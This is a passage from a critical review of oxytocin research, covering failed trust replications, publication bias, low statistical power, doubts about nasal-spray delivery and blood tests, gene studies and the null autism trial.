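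Lane and colleagues also considered whether the 2010 result was luck. They could not formally exclude it, but the probability of getting such a large difference by chance is well below one in a billion. Nor could a small real effect, with a d of 0.2, plausibly have reached 2.29 by luck with 60 people. Something systematic must have separated the two groups. A larger experiment run in the same way would probably have found the same difference, with an even smaller p-value.

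The two replications combined gave an effect size (d) of −0.12, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.43 to 0.19. That rules out an effect anywhere near as large as the original, but not a small one. The researchers calculated that the 2010 experiment had only an 11 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.19.

### What was in the file drawer

The failed replications led the group to look at the rest of its work. In *Is there a Publication Bias in Behavioural Intranasal Oxytocin Research on Humans?*, Lane, Luminet and colleagues (2016) examined their own unpublished results, which researchers call "the file drawer". Nave, who had led the 2015 review of the trust game, was a co-author.

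Between 2009 and 2014 the laboratory had run eight studies with 453 people and 25 tasks. Besides trust, the tasks covered empathy, guilt, jealousy, pain, sleep, conformity and reactions to a crying baby. Oxytocin had a significant overall effect in only one task, the original envelope task. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 25 tasks.

The published record looked different. Five articles had come out of four of the eight studies, and four of the five reported an effect of oxytocin. According to these articles, oxytocin makes people trust reliable partners with their money, trust a stranger with their secrets, share their emotions more willingly and, if they have trouble identifying their own feelings, read other people's better. Only the claim about secrets rested on an overall effect. The other three depended on a moderator or on a contrast between conditions, such as reliable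 versus unreliable partners. The laboratory had found five such interactions in its 25 tasks, and Lane and colleagues conceded that findings of this kind, including one of their own, usually come from looking through the data afterwards.

One of those articles, the group's other 2010 trust paper on the trust game with reliable and unreliable partners, also contained an error. In a footnote to their table of results, the researchers explained that the original analysis had treated several decisions by the same player as independent. A correct analysis found no significant effect on trust (p = 0.294), in line with the 2015 reanalysis by Nave and colleagues. The only significant effect was on investments with the computer.

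The group had tried to publish some of the unpublished results. Journals rejected the conformity study once and two others twice each, one on compassion and one on wanting what other people look at. One journal rejected the failed envelope replication before another accepted it. The group had given up on other null results without submitting them.

The study of wanting what others look at also shows how much a result can depend on a small decision. The 2015 paper reported that oxytocin increased this desire once two men with extreme scores were removed (p < 0.007). The 2016 paper lists the same experiment among its null results, with a d of 0.19 and an interval from −0.22 to 0.60. Both analyses are defensible, and a laboratory that wanted a positive paper could have led with the one that found an effect.

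Averaged over all the psychological tasks, the effect of oxytocin was almost exactly zero (d = 0.003, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.10). This average mixes trust with jealousy and guilt, so it could hide a real effect on one behaviour. The interval is also narrower than a single measurement on about 440 people would allow, which suggests that the calculation treated several results from the same person as independent. For trust alone, the estimate was 0.04, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.30.

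Lane and colleagues also estimated how many studies other laboratories had left unpublished. They divided their five articles by the 13 psychological and bodily outcomes they had studied, which gave a publication rate of 38.5 per cent. Applying that rate to 626 search results for psychology papers on oxytocin in humans suggested about 1,000 missing studies. This estimate is little more than a guess, because one laboratory is a tiny sample, and a laboratory that discloses its unpublished results may well have more of them than most. The laboratory's 25 tasks are better evidence, because readers can compare what it found with what it had published.

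### Why small studies mislead

Most of the group's studies had about 30 people in each condition, which was normal in the field. Suppose that oxytocin really does increase some kind of trust, with a true d of 0.2, and that a laboratory tests it on 29 people per group, as in the 2005 trust experiment. The observed d will differ from 0.2 by chance. Its standard error is about

√(1/29 + 1/29) ≈ 0.263.

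For a two-sided test to give a significant result, the observed d has to be at least 1.96 standard errors away from zero:

1.96 × 0.263 ≈ 0.52.

The true effect is 0.2, so the laboratory therefore needs luck to observe the 0.52 required for significance. It will get a significant result about 12 per cent of the time, which is the study's power. Every significant result in the right direction will be at least 2.6 times the true effect. The average d among these results will be about 0.64, more than three times the true value, and roughly one significant result in 40 will point in the wrong direction.

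Suppose that 100 laboratories each run this experiment and only the significant results are published. Readers see about a dozen papers that mostly agree and report a medium to large effect, even though none of the researchers has cheated or made a mistake.

The problem then affects replications. A careful researcher who reads those papers and plans a replication to detect a d of 0.64 will calculate that 40 people per group give 80 per cent power. If the true d is 0.2, the power is about 15 per cent, so the replication will probably fail, and that failure would provide almost no evidence about whether the effect exists. The same arithmetic applies to any comparison of two small sets of noisy scores, including those from a language model's answers to a few dozen test questions.

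Testing each person on both oxytocin and placebo takes far fewer people than comparing two separate groups. But *Advances in the field of intranasal oxytocin research* points out that learning and memory effects can rule out this design, and that it doesn't suit tasks that work only once. The envelope task is an example, because someone who has already decided whether to tape an envelope containing their sexual secrets will not come to that decision fresh a second time.

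### How weak were the studies, and how many findings are false?

The example is close to what researchers did. Quintana (2020), in *Most oxytocin administration studies are statistically underpowered*, calculated the power of 107 studies from 35 meta-analyses and found a mean of 12.2 per cent and a median of 7.8 per cent. Power did not noticeably improve between 2010 and 2017, despite repeated calls for larger samples, and it was no higher in studies of patients than in studies of healthy people.

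These figures depend on the size of the true effect, which nobody knows, so Quintana used the average effect from each meta-analysis. The median of those averages was only 0.14. Power can't fall below 5 per cent in this calculation, because a test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result that often even when the drug does nothing. With a median power of 7.8 per cent, the typical study was only slightly more likely to get a significant result than a study of an inert spray.

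In *Statistical and Methodological Considerations for the Interpretation of Intranasal Oxytocin Studies* (2016), Walum, Waldman and Young had earlier assumed somewhat larger effects and estimated average statistical power at 16 per cent in studies of healthy people and 12 per cent in clinical trials. They concluded that most published findings about the spray probably did not reflect true effects.

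That conclusion also depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses about oxytocin are true, studies with 16 per cent power will detect 16 of them. They will also produce significant results for 45 of the 900 false ones (5 per cent), so about three quarters of the significant findings will be false. With 80 per cent power, they would detect 80 of the true hypotheses, and the false share would fall to 36 per cent.

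If half of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, however, only about a quarter of the significant findings are false, even with 16 per cent power. Lane and colleagues credit the 2016 analysis with an estimate that over 80 per cent of findings in the field are false. In the simple version of the calculation, with one test per study and no bias, the false share is that high only if fewer than about one hypothesis in 14 is true. Running many tests per study, as most laboratories did, raises the false share. It is therefore reasonable to judge that most findings are false in a field that tried oxytocin on almost every social behaviour, but nobody has measured the actual share.

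In this calculation, a hypothesis is false only if oxytocin has no effect at all. If oxytocin instead has tiny effects on many behaviours, few of the findings are false, but nearly all of them report effects larger than the real ones.

The Belgian group and two outside colleagues also reviewed 117 articles for claims that oxytocin's effect depends on the person or the situation (Mierop, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2020, *How can intranasal oxytocin research be trusted?*). If such effects are real, larger studies should detect them more often, but the rate of significant results was unrelated to sample size or power. This would be expected if most of the findings were due to chance, but it could also happen if researchers chose bigger samples when they expected smaller effects. For most of these effects, nobody had attempted a replication, and most of the attempted replications had failed.

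Leng and colleagues note that many fields, not just oxytocin research, publish more significant results than their studies had the statistical power to produce. However, when Quintana tested 18 of the meta-analyses for such an excess, he found it in only three. He concluded that publication bias did not seem to be widespread, at least in the main analyses that papers report. This test can easily miss a moderate excess when a meta-analysis contains only a few small studies, so his result doesn't refute the Belgian group's account, but it does suggest that their laboratory may not have been typical.

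### Null results that were too imprecise

Low power is just as much of a problem for sceptics. The experiment in the example above misses a real effect 88 per cent of the time, so one would expect small studies to leave many unpublished null results whether the drug is useless or has modest effects.

Quintana (2018), in *Revisiting non-significant effects of intranasal oxytocin using equivalence tests*, applied this point to the Belgian file drawer. He tested whether each of 34 non-significant effects from the laboratory's data was precise enough to count as evidence of absence. Twenty-five of them (73.5 per cent) were not. Taken one at a time, most of the null results therefore provided little evidence for or against an effect of oxytocin, although the group had described itself as having turned from "believers" into "skeptics".

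Meta-analysis is of limited help. In his later paper, Quintana found that 26 of the 35 meta-analyses reported no significant effect. None of the 26 could rule out an effect of d = 0.1 or more, four could rule out 0.2 or more, and 13 could rule out 0.3 or more. Whether oxytocin "doesn't work" therefore depends on the smallest effect someone cares about. A d of 0.3 may be a sensible minimum for an expensive treatment, but it is far too high for testing a theory about what the hormone does, because the typical average effect was 0.14.

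A group in the United States took up the challenge by publishing *Null results of oxytocin and vasopressin administration* (Tabak, Teed and colleagues, 2019). The researchers gave 125 students oxytocin, the related hormone vasopressin or a placebo. The students did six tasks, which included spotting lies in investment pitches, judging how trustworthy faces looked and reporting their empathy after a distressing film. Neither hormone had an overall effect on any of 18 outcomes. Using equivalence tests and a second kind of analysis, the researchers concluded that between 47 and 83 per cent of the 36 comparisons, depending on the method, were sensitive enough to show that an effect was absent.

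This is much less conclusive than it sounds. The published test scores imply that Tabak and colleagues set the limit for each equivalence test at the smallest effect the task could detect with 80 per cent power, a d of about 0.6 to 0.8. Passing such a test shows that oxytocin does not have a large effect on, say, spotting lies, but it does not rule out effects of the size that the meta-analyses suggest. The groups had about 42 students each, and an equivalence test with a good chance of ruling out a d of 0.2 would have needed about 430 in each.

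## What the nasal spray, the blood tests and the gene studies measured

The evidence linking oxytocin to human trust came from nasal spray experiments, blood tests and studies of variants in the gene for the hormone's receptor. Support from all three makes the claim much stronger only if each method tracks what oxytocin does in the brain. For years, most researchers assumed that each did.

### Why researchers assumed that the spray reaches the brain

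Very little oxytocin crosses the blood–brain barrier, a tight lining in the brain's blood vessels that keeps out most large molecules. The vole experimenters avoided the problem by pumping the hormone straight into the brain, but researchers can't do that to student volunteers. A nasal spray seemed to offer another route into the brain, because the nerves for smell and facial sensation run there from the lining of the nose, and the hormone might travel along them.

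The main evidence for this came from Born, Lange and colleagues (2002), in *Sniffing neuropeptides*. They tested three substances, but not oxytocin. The closest was vasopressin, a hormone with a similar structure. After a dose of 80 units, vasopressin in the cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain and spinal cord, rose up to fourfold within ten minutes. After 40 units, the rise took up to an hour. The trust experiments used 24 units of oxytocin. Nave and colleagues found that most oxytocin papers relied on the 2002 experiment to justify the spray, and in 2015 they knew of no independent replication.

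Earlier research on vasopressin should have been a warning. Leng and colleagues recount that an earlier generation of researchers, following De Wied's theory, believed that vasopressin in the blood acted on the brain to improve memory. The first trials of a vasopressin spray in people with cognitive impairment looked promising, but larger ones failed. Researchers then found that only tiny amounts entered the brain, and that vasopressin in the body raises blood pressure. This makes an animal more alert, which can change its performance on a memory test without directly affecting memory.

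### What later studies found in people and monkeys

The first human test of whether sprayed oxytocin itself raises levels in spinal fluid appeared eight years after the trust experiment. In *Elevated cerebrospinal fluid and blood concentrations of oxytocin following its intranasal administration*, Striepens, Kendrick and colleagues (2013) studied 15 men who already needed a spinal tap for medical reasons. Eleven took the usual 24 units of oxytocin and four took a placebo. Each man gave one sample of spinal fluid, 45, 60 or 75 minutes after the spray.

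At 45 and 60 minutes, the men on oxytocin had no more of it in their spinal fluid than the men on placebo. At 75 minutes they had about 64 per cent more, but this figure is from three men, and only one man on placebo gave a sample at that time. Nave and colleagues object that the statistical test was unsuitable for such small groups. Striepens and colleagues concede that these three may have absorbed the spray better than the others.

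Many participants in the behavioural experiments may have made their decisions before the hormone had risen measurably. *The effect of intranasal oxytocin on social reward processing in humans*, a 2023 review, found that researchers started their tasks 30 to 50 minutes after the spray, often without giving a reason. The 2005 trust game began at 50 minutes. A rise in the brain takes time to show up in fluid from the lower back, but Striepens and colleagues put this delay at only five or ten minutes.

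The amounts were also small. The men on placebo had about 19 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of oxytocin per millilitre of spinal fluid, so a rise of 64 per cent adds about 12. An adult has roughly 150 millilitres of this fluid, so the extra oxytocin came to about 2 billionths of a gram, or 0.005 per cent of the dose (a rough calculation that is not in the paper). Leng and colleagues cite an older estimate of 0.002 per cent. The spray's defenders prefer a pig experiment in which about 0.1 per cent arrived. In a person, that share of the usual dose would raise the concentration by roughly 250 picograms per millilitre if it were all present at once, far more than the rise Striepens and colleagues measured.

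Researchers can do more invasive tests on monkeys than on people, and monkeys' noses are more like ours than rats' noses are. Dal Monte, Noble and colleagues (2014) gave 15 macaques oxytocin and took spinal fluid after 40 minutes (*CSF and Blood Oxytocin Concentration Changes following Intranasal Delivery in Macaque*). Nave and colleagues count this as one of two macaque studies that found a rise in oxytocin. A third study found no rise after a spray but did find one after a nebuliser, which delivers a fine mist.

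A rise in oxytocin could also come from the animal's own brain, if the spray prompts it to release the hormone. To rule this out, *Oxytocin by intranasal and intravenous routes reaches the cerebrospinal fluid* (2018) used oxytocin labelled with a heavy form of hydrogen, which a mass spectrometer can distinguish from the natural hormone. The labelled oxytocin reached the spinal fluid of macaques, but giving it through the nose worked no better than giving it through a vein. An hour after the same nasal dose, four monkeys had 11, 16, 67 and 221 picograms per millilitre in their spinal fluid, a twentyfold range.

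The same group, Lee, Shnitko and colleagues, then looked at brain tissue in *Labeled oxytocin administered via the intranasal route reaches the brain* (2020). They gave labelled oxytocin to six macaques, four through the nose and two by injection, and examined up to 12 brain regions in each about two hours later. They found measurable amounts only after nasal dosing and concluded that the nasal route bypasses the blood–brain barrier. In one monkey, the striatum, a region involved in motivation, contained nearly four times as much labelled oxytocin as the animal's own. The group estimated that this was more than enough to activate the receptors.

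This is the best evidence that the spray can work as intended, but it consists of five measurable readings from three monkeys. The fourth monkey dosed through the nose had only traces, and so did one of the two that received an injection. No monkey had a measurable amount in the amygdala, a fear-related region that features in many brain-scan studies of oxytocin. The monkey with the high reading in the striatum had received 40 units, while the two that received 80 had no detectable amount there.

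Some oxytocin apparently reaches the brain, but delivery is erratic, so experiments need more participants. If the spray reaches its target in only half the participants, the average effect is half as large, and detecting it takes about four times as many people.

### Effects that start in the body

Most of the spray never gets near the brain. Much of it ends up in the gut, and enough enters the blood to raise its oxytocin level well above normal. Many organs have oxytocin receptors, so the hormone could change how a person feels, and therefore behaves, without entering the brain. Leng and colleagues mention appetite, libido, stress and mood as possible routes.

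Researchers can test whether the spray's effects depend on more than oxytocin in the blood by comparing it with an injection that produces similar blood levels. *Advances in the field of intranasal oxytocin research*, a review that defends the spray, describes an experiment in which the spray affected social judgements and brain activity but an injection of 1 unit did not. Another group later injected 10 units, which reduced blood flow in the amygdala as the spray did, although some other regions responded differently. The review suggests that a high enough dose in the blood may cross into the brain. The hormone could equally have acted on the body, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

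The field lacks a simple way to check that a dose of oxytocin has reached its receptors. For many drugs, researchers can inject a radioactive tracer and see on a scan whether the drug has occupied its receptors, but in 2020 no such tracer existed for oxytocin in humans. A blood sample shows only that the hormone entered the blood, and a saliva sample is probably less informative. In *Salivary and plasmatic oxytocin are not reliable trait markers*, oxytocin in saliva was still raised nearly two hours after a spray or nebuliser, but not after an injection. The most likely reason is that some of the dose had drained from the nose into the mouth.

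Some researchers treat a change in the amygdala's response to emotional faces as a sign that the oxytocin has reached the brain. In one experiment on men, 24 units reduced that response, 12 had no effect and 48 increased it. Another group, using a different device, found an effect at 8 units but not at 24. In women, the response increased at every dose tested. The biology may really be this complicated, but if the response can fall, rise or stay the same when oxytocin reaches the brain, the scan can't show whether a particular participant received an effective dose.

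None of this invalidates a randomised experiment. If chance decides who gets oxytocin and the groups then behave differently, the spray caused the difference, wherever it acted. The 2026 result in low-trusting men could be right even if hardly any oxytocin reached their brains, though its explanation would change. Null results are harder to interpret, because the hormone may have no effect on trust or may not have reached the brain. But anyone who blames a failed replication on poor delivery has to explain why the same dose by the same route worked in 2005.

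### How a blood test for oxytocin can go wrong

Most laboratories measure oxytocin with antibodies, proteins that bind to a particular molecule. They mix the blood sample with antibodies and a fixed amount of oxytocin labelled with either a radioactive atom or an enzyme that produces a colour. Natural and labelled oxytocin compete for places on the antibodies, so the more natural oxytocin the sample contains, the less labelled oxytocin binds and the weaker the signal from the antibodies.

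Anything else that keeps the labelled oxytocin from binding also produces a high reading. Plasma, the liquid part of blood, is full of large proteins, and some of these attach to the test's antibodies and block the labelled oxytocin. Laboratories can remove the proteins first, a step called extraction, but this is slow and expensive. Many researchers skipped it, some of them against the recommendation of their kit's manufacturer.

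*Lack of Association between Human Plasma Oxytocin and Interpersonal Trust* (Christensen, Shiyanov and colleagues, 2014) collected 47 papers that reported normal oxytocin levels. The average level was about 10 picograms per millilitre in the 24 papers that used extraction and 361 in the 23 that skipped it. Nave and colleagues estimated that skipping extraction overstates oxytocin levels by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

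Leng and colleagues cite several comparisons in which readings from the same blood with and without extraction were uncorrelated. In those cases, readings without extraction are almost useless for telling who has more oxytocin. If every reading were instead exactly 35 times too high, the error would matter little for most purposes, because people with more oxytocin would still score higher than people with less.

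Christensen and colleagues tested how accurately two common kits measure oxytocin in blood. They took blood from 13 people, divided each person's plasma into portions and added 10 picograms of oxytocin per millilitre to half of them. They then measured every portion with both kits, one of which uses a radioactive label and the other an enzyme, with and without extraction. An accurate test should read 10 picograms per millilitre higher in a person's spiked plasma than in their unspiked plasma.

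With extraction, both kits came close to the added amount. Without it, the enzyme kit's results were so erratic that the group calculated a study would need 28 people to detect the added hormone, compared with about three after extraction. The radioactive kit did detect the added hormone without extraction, but its readings were well under 10 picograms in all 13 people. (Nave and colleagues write that both kits missed it, which is slightly too harsh.) The added amount was as large as the average level in the papers that used extraction.

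Measurement problems remain after extraction. On cleaned samples from the same 13 people, the enzyme kit averaged 14 picograms per millilitre and the radioactive kit 1.1. Their rankings of the people were similar but far from identical. Nave and colleagues also cite evidence that some kits react to substances other than oxytocin even in cleaned plasma.

### Trust and oxytocin in the blood

Two of the three studies that related blood levels to behaviour in a game of trust used uncleaned plasma. Zak, Kurzban and Matzner published the first in 2005, the same year Zak co-published the spray experiment. Among 96 people, they found no link between oxytocin and the amount investors sent, but trustees with more oxytocin returned somewhat more money (one-sided p = 0.021). The spray experiment, by contrast, found an effect on investors and none on trustees.

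The other study, *U-Shaped Relation between Plasma Oxytocin Levels and Behavior in the Trust Game* (Zhong, Monakhov and colleagues, 2012), was far larger. It tested 1,158 students in Singapore, who played the game and gave blood several days later. The average reading was 214 picograms per millilitre, about 20 times the average in papers that used extraction. Investors with higher readings did not send more money overall. But when the researchers allowed for a curved relationship, the fifth of students with the highest readings and the fifth with the lowest sent about 16 per cent more than the middle fifth.

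The p-value for the curve was 0.002, but it explained only 1 per cent of the variation in trust and was significant in men but not in women. Zhong and colleagues note that the data from Zak's study may suggest the opposite shape, with the most trust in the middle. A sample of more than a thousand makes an estimate precise, but it doesn't ensure that the kit measures oxytocin. If the kit partly responded to other proteins, the curve might describe a weak link between trust and those proteins, or no real link.

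Zhong and colleagues skipped extraction because it can remove real oxytocin along with the interfering proteins, and it leaves some samples with too little to detect. They also cite one comparison in which readings with and without extraction correlated at 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, though the correlation in another was 0.09. These are fair points, and skipping extraction may well do more damage with some kits than with others. But they also argue that uncleaned readings must mean something because other researchers have linked them to many kinds of behaviour. This is a poor defence, because many such links are probably false in a field full of small studies.

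Christensen and colleagues ran the third study, which used extraction. Pairs of participants agreed to keep each other's secret, and each then privately decided whether to reveal it to an experimenter. Misplaced trust could cost up to 60 dollars each time. The researchers took up to 12 blood samples from each of 82 people during the day and found no significant link between oxytocin and either trusting or trustworthy behaviour. This is weaker evidence than the number of samples suggests. About a third of the participants broke an agreement at some point, but this happened in only about one decision in eight, so there was little mistrust to compare. Oxytocin in the blood also halves within three or four minutes, so the samples could have missed a short burst.

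Even a perfect blood test might be a poor measure of oxytocin in the brain. Nave and colleagues found four human studies that measured oxytocin in both blood and spinal fluid, and only one reported a positive correlation.

Practice has changed slowly, as recent work shows. *Music's context-dependent influence on oxytocin, social bonding, and emotion regulation*, a 2026 review, lists one study with levels from 0.59 to about 26 picograms per millilitre after extraction and another with levels as high as 7,500 without it. *Oxytocin levels do not change around a meal*, a recent study of adults with obesity, used unextracted plasma. So did *Interplay of plasma Oxytocin and oxytocin receptor gene methylation levels on empathy*, a 2025 study of older adults. One reason it gives is that unextracted readings relate more strongly to behaviour. But choosing a measure because it correlates with the expected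 outcome makes false links more likely and doesn't show that the measure is accurate.

### The search for a trust gene

The gene studies had a reasonable basis, since twin studies indicate that differences in trust are partly inherited, and disabling oxytocin genes in rodents changes their social behaviour. Researchers looked in the human oxytocin receptor gene for places where people's DNA differs by a single letter, and tested whether people with one letter were more trusting than people with another.

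The gene has several dozen such places, and researchers commonly study more than ten of them. Suppose that none has any effect on trust. If a team tests ten at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If the team tests both trust and trustworthiness, it runs 20 tests and the chance rises to about 64 per cent. This assumes the tests are independent. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, which lowers the figures somewhat, but trying different subgroups or questionnaires raises them again.

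In 2012 Krueger and colleagues reported that a common variant, rs53576, was associated with investment in the trust game among 108 people. Nave and colleagues describe a study of 684 Swedish twins by Apicella and colleagues as a failure to replicate this, although it was published two years earlier. Other small studies had linked the same variant to empathy, parenting and autism. A 2014 meta-analysis of this variant and one other, covering 13,547 people, found no statistically significant combined effect. Leng and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, with more than 8,000 people, that found no effect of rs53576 on empathy.

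A search across the whole genome helps to explain these failures. Benjamin and colleagues studied economic and political preferences, including trust, in 9,836 people and found that no single variant explained more than 1.25 per cent of the differences between people in any of these preferences. By a rough calculation not in their paper, a study of 108 people has about a one-in-five chance of detecting a variant that explains 1.25 per cent. For a variant that explains 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 6 per cent, barely higher than for a variant with no effect. Nave and colleagues suggest that finding the real effects will take around 20,000 people.

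The receptor could still matter for trust despite these results. A common variant may barely change how the receptor works, and if so, comparing people with different variants would reveal little about what the receptor does.

Some researchers have since moved from studying the DNA sequence to studying methylation, chemical tags on the DNA that can affect how active a gene is. *Variation in DNA methylation of the oxytocin gene* (2026) reports that people with more tags at three sites in the oxytocin gene invested less in the trust game. The spray had no effect on trust in this study, whatever a person's tags. The paper calls the link preliminary and acknowledges that the study can't show whether the tags make any difference in the brain, because it didn't measure the gene's activity or the hormone. Early studies of single variants looked much like this, so the new link needs testing in a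 large new sample before other research relies on it.

### What better methods can rescue

*Advances in the field of intranasal oxytocin research* accepts much of this criticism. It argues that researchers moved too quickly to behaviour and treatment, before working out how the spray acts and at what dose, but that they can now correct this. It cites a rat study in which more than 95 per cent of the sprayed oxytocin found in the brain had come directly from the nose. It also cites a study of mice that cannot make oxytocin, so any found in their brains must have come from outside. Leng and colleagues object that the mouse experimenters collected samples through a probe that damages blood vessels in the brain, so the hormone may have leaked in from the blood.

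The spray is the most promising of the three methods because experimenters can assign it at random. They could add a group that receives an injection, compare several doses and state in advance when they will test people. These changes would make a positive result easier to interpret, but a null result would remain ambiguous until someone can measure delivery in each participant.

Blood testing is improving too, but *Oxytocin*, a 2025 review of the hormone in pituitary disease, reports that no standardised, validated test exists yet. Better equipment can still give wrong results. One group used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, and reported 500 to 1,200 picograms of "total" oxytocin per millilitre of plasma. Another group repeated the procedure with a more exact instrument and found that the signal came from other molecules of nearly the same mass.

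A more promising approach is to test the blood measure where a response is likely. *Neurophysin-I dynamics upon different pituitary provocation tests in healthy participants*, a 2026 study, used drugs and salt infusions intended to stimulate the pituitary gland. It measured oxytocin after extraction, as well as neurophysin I, a protein the body makes along with oxytocin. If both rise after the same stimulus, a laboratory has some reason to believe its oxytocin readings. Most studies that linked blood levels to trust, parenting or love had no such positive control.

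## How the claim about oxytocin changed, and how it fared in autism trials and in voles

While researchers argued over what the spray studies and blood tests measured, the public claim about oxytocin grew broader. Its best-known advocate was Paul Zak, an American economist who co-wrote the 2005 trust paper. He presented oxytocin as a key to human morality in a popular 2011 talk and his 2012 book *The Moral Molecule*, and he also recommended eight hugs a day.

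The experiments had shown much less than this. In the 2005 experiment, trustees given oxytocin returned no more money than those who weren't, and returning money you could keep is surely more moral than investing it. Zak's blood study did link oxytocin to how much trustees returned, but the link was modest, and the study measured oxytocin in plasma that hadn't been cleaned first.

There was even less evidence for products such as Liquid Trust, oxytocin sprays that people were supposed to wear on their clothes so that others nearby would trust them. It is doubtful how much oxytocin reaches the brain even when it is sprayed directly into the nose, and none of the trust experiments tested oxytocin worn on another person's clothes.

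People are still encouraged to raise their oxytocin by touching friends, listening to music and exercising, as Sanders notes in a 2025 article for the University of California, Berkeley.

### A mind-reading result and its replications

Scientists made bold claims too. Leng and colleagues discuss a well-known 2007 paper by Domes and colleagues, *Oxytocin improves "mind-reading" in humans*. Thirty people looked at 36 photographs and chose which of four adjectives described the emotion in each. They got about 27 right after oxytocin and about 26 after a placebo, a difference significant on a one-sided test. The effect looked clearer when Domes and colleagues counted only the 18 harder photographs.

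Several groups repeated the test, with mixed results. One group, which included an author of the original paper, tested 80 people twice and found no overall effect. People on oxytocin did slightly better in the first session but not in the second, and the researchers highlighted the first session in their abstract. Radke and de Bruijn found no effect on easy or hard photographs. They also measured empathy in three ways, and none was related to people's test scores on oxytocin or on placebo. But one measure was related to scores on oxytocin after they adjusted for scores on placebo, and they reported this in their abstract.

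Macchia and colleagues found that people scored worse when given oxytocin. They concluded that the mixed results "highlight the complexity" of its effects. This may be true, but the conclusion would also have fitted if scores had improved or stayed the same. Leng and colleagues suspect that researchers are reluctant to contradict a highly cited paper.

### When is a moderator a discovery?

Bartz and colleagues gave the most influential explanation for such mixed results in a 2011 review, *Social effects of oxytocin in humans*. Only about half of the studies they examined had found an average effect across all participants. They argued that researchers should stop expecting one, because the effect of oxytocin depends on the person and the situation. The year before, they had reported that oxytocin helped only less socially skilled men to judge another person's feelings.

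The idea that oxytocin helps the less socially skilled was reasonable, since many drugs help only people who have something wrong with them. It can also be tested if researchers name the moderator before looking at the results. Oxytocin should help less socially skilled people again in a new sample, and it should help them more than it helps others. Failure on either point in a large enough study would count against the idea. The claim that "context matters" can't be tested until someone specifies which context changes oxytocin's effect and in which direction.

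Researchers are using a moderator to rescue their main claim when they choose the moderator from many candidates after the main effect has failed, then treat the claim as saved. The analysis may be honest and the moderator may even be real, but establishing it as a discovery takes a second study that could contradict it. Vogt and colleagues ran such a study on low-trusting men in 2026.

A rough calculation, which does not come from Bartz and colleagues, helps in judging the literature on moderators. Suppose oxytocin works in half of the participants and does nothing in the other half. The difference between the two halves is then twice the average effect, but its standard error is also twice as large, because each half contains fewer people. A study therefore has about the same chance of detecting the difference as the average effect.

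If such simple moderators explained the mixed results, main effects should appear about as often as interactions. The Belgian laboratory that released its unpublished results had found one main effect and five interactions in 25 tasks. Perhaps oxytocin has opposite effects on different people, or works only in a small minority. Or the laboratory may have tested more interactions than main effects, which would produce the same pattern even if the spray had no effect.

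### Group loyalty, attention and anxiety

Other researchers tried to replace "trust" with a better description of what oxytocin does. In 2010 De Dreu and colleagues proposed that it makes people favour their own group. They divided men into small groups and gave each man money that he could keep, put into a pool that helped his own group, or put into a pool that also harmed a rival group. Men on oxytocin gave more to the first pool but not to the second. De Dreu and colleagues called this "parochial altruism".

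Their account predicts more generosity towards insiders and no such increase towards outsiders. An equal increase towards both would count against it, as would a large study that found no change towards insiders. In the 2020 replication, oxytocin did not increase transfers between men who had just met, but a defender could fairly reply that eight minutes around a table is too short for strangers to become a group. The 2026 result is harder to reconcile with this account, because the low-trusting men sent more money to people they never met and had no particular reason to see as insiders.

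A broader proposal is that oxytocin heightens attention to social cues, pleasant or unpleasant. *Advances in the field of intranasal oxytocin research* favours this view and cites experiments in which oxytocin increased envy, gloating or aggression. These results are hard to explain if oxytocin is a trust hormone, but easier if it makes a rival's success or a provocation harder to ignore.

If this is right, oxytocin should increase trust in a friendly partner, reduce it in a hostile one, and leave it about the same when the player knows nothing about the partner. But the account can be made to fit almost any result afterwards. If trust falls, researchers can say the cues must have been negative, which is roughly what the 2020 team suggested when social contact failed to help. To test the account, researchers would have to establish in advance, with a separate group of people, which cues are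 friendly, and check that oxytocin changes where participants look. An effect without social cues would count against the account, and the anonymous game of 2026 comes close to that.

Leng and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, raised by Churchland and Winkielman, that all of oxytocin's social effects come from reducing anxiety. If so, other calming drugs should have similar effects, and oxytocin should also reduce fear of things that aren't social. The men in the 2005 experiment did not report feeling calmer, which is some evidence against this. But few studies have controlled for anxiety, so it is still unclear whether this explanation is right.

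### The autism trials

Autism was the obvious place to test whether oxytocin helps people with social difficulties. According to Duke Health, Jeremy Veenstra-VanderWeele, one of the investigators in the largest trial, said that doctors had prescribed oxytocin nasal spray to thousands of autistic children before anyone had tested it properly. *Intranasal Oxytocin in Pediatric Populations* reviews 15 trials of the spray in children, most of them in autism, and 14 of the 15 were small, with between 18 and 87 participants.

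The exception was the trial that Sikich, Kolevzon and colleagues (2021) reported in *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder*. They enrolled 290 children aged 3 to 17 at seven American centres and gave them a daily spray of oxytocin or placebo for 24 weeks. The target dose was 48 units a day, twice the single dose used in the trust experiments, and some children took up to 80. For the main outcome, a parent or guardian filled in a 13-item questionnaire on social withdrawal, scored from 0 to 39, where lower is better.

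Scores fell by 3.7 points on oxytocin and by 3.5 on placebo. The difference was 0.2 points in favour of oxytocin, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 points in its favour to 1.0 against it (p = 0.61). Other measures of social behaviour showed no benefit either.

Unlike most null results in this field, this one is informative. Sikich and colleagues decided beforehand that a difference of 5 points would matter to patients, and they needed 71 children per group for 90 per cent power to detect it. They recruited about twice that number to look at subgroups. The largest benefit within the confidence interval is less than a third of that difference.

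The placebo result also helps explain why the treatment had seemed promising. Average scores at the start were between 11 and 12, so children on placebo improved by about 30 per cent. A doctor who prescribed oxytocin and saw that much improvement would naturally have credited the spray. In the trial, 49 per cent of parents correctly guessed which spray their child was taking, about what they would get by chance.

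Sikich and colleagues also found no benefit among children who spoke fluently, those who spoke little, or those with more severe social withdrawal at the start. An earlier, smaller trial had found a benefit on one measure, but only after adjusting for the children's blood oxytocin levels before treatment. The same adjustment made no difference in the Sikich trial.

The trial used a modified questionnaire that nobody had formally validated, and the researchers did not know how much oxytocin reached the children's brains. Months of daily treatment may also blunt a response that a single dose would produce. So the result is strong evidence against this treatment, but weaker evidence about how one dose affects a healthy adult in a trust game.

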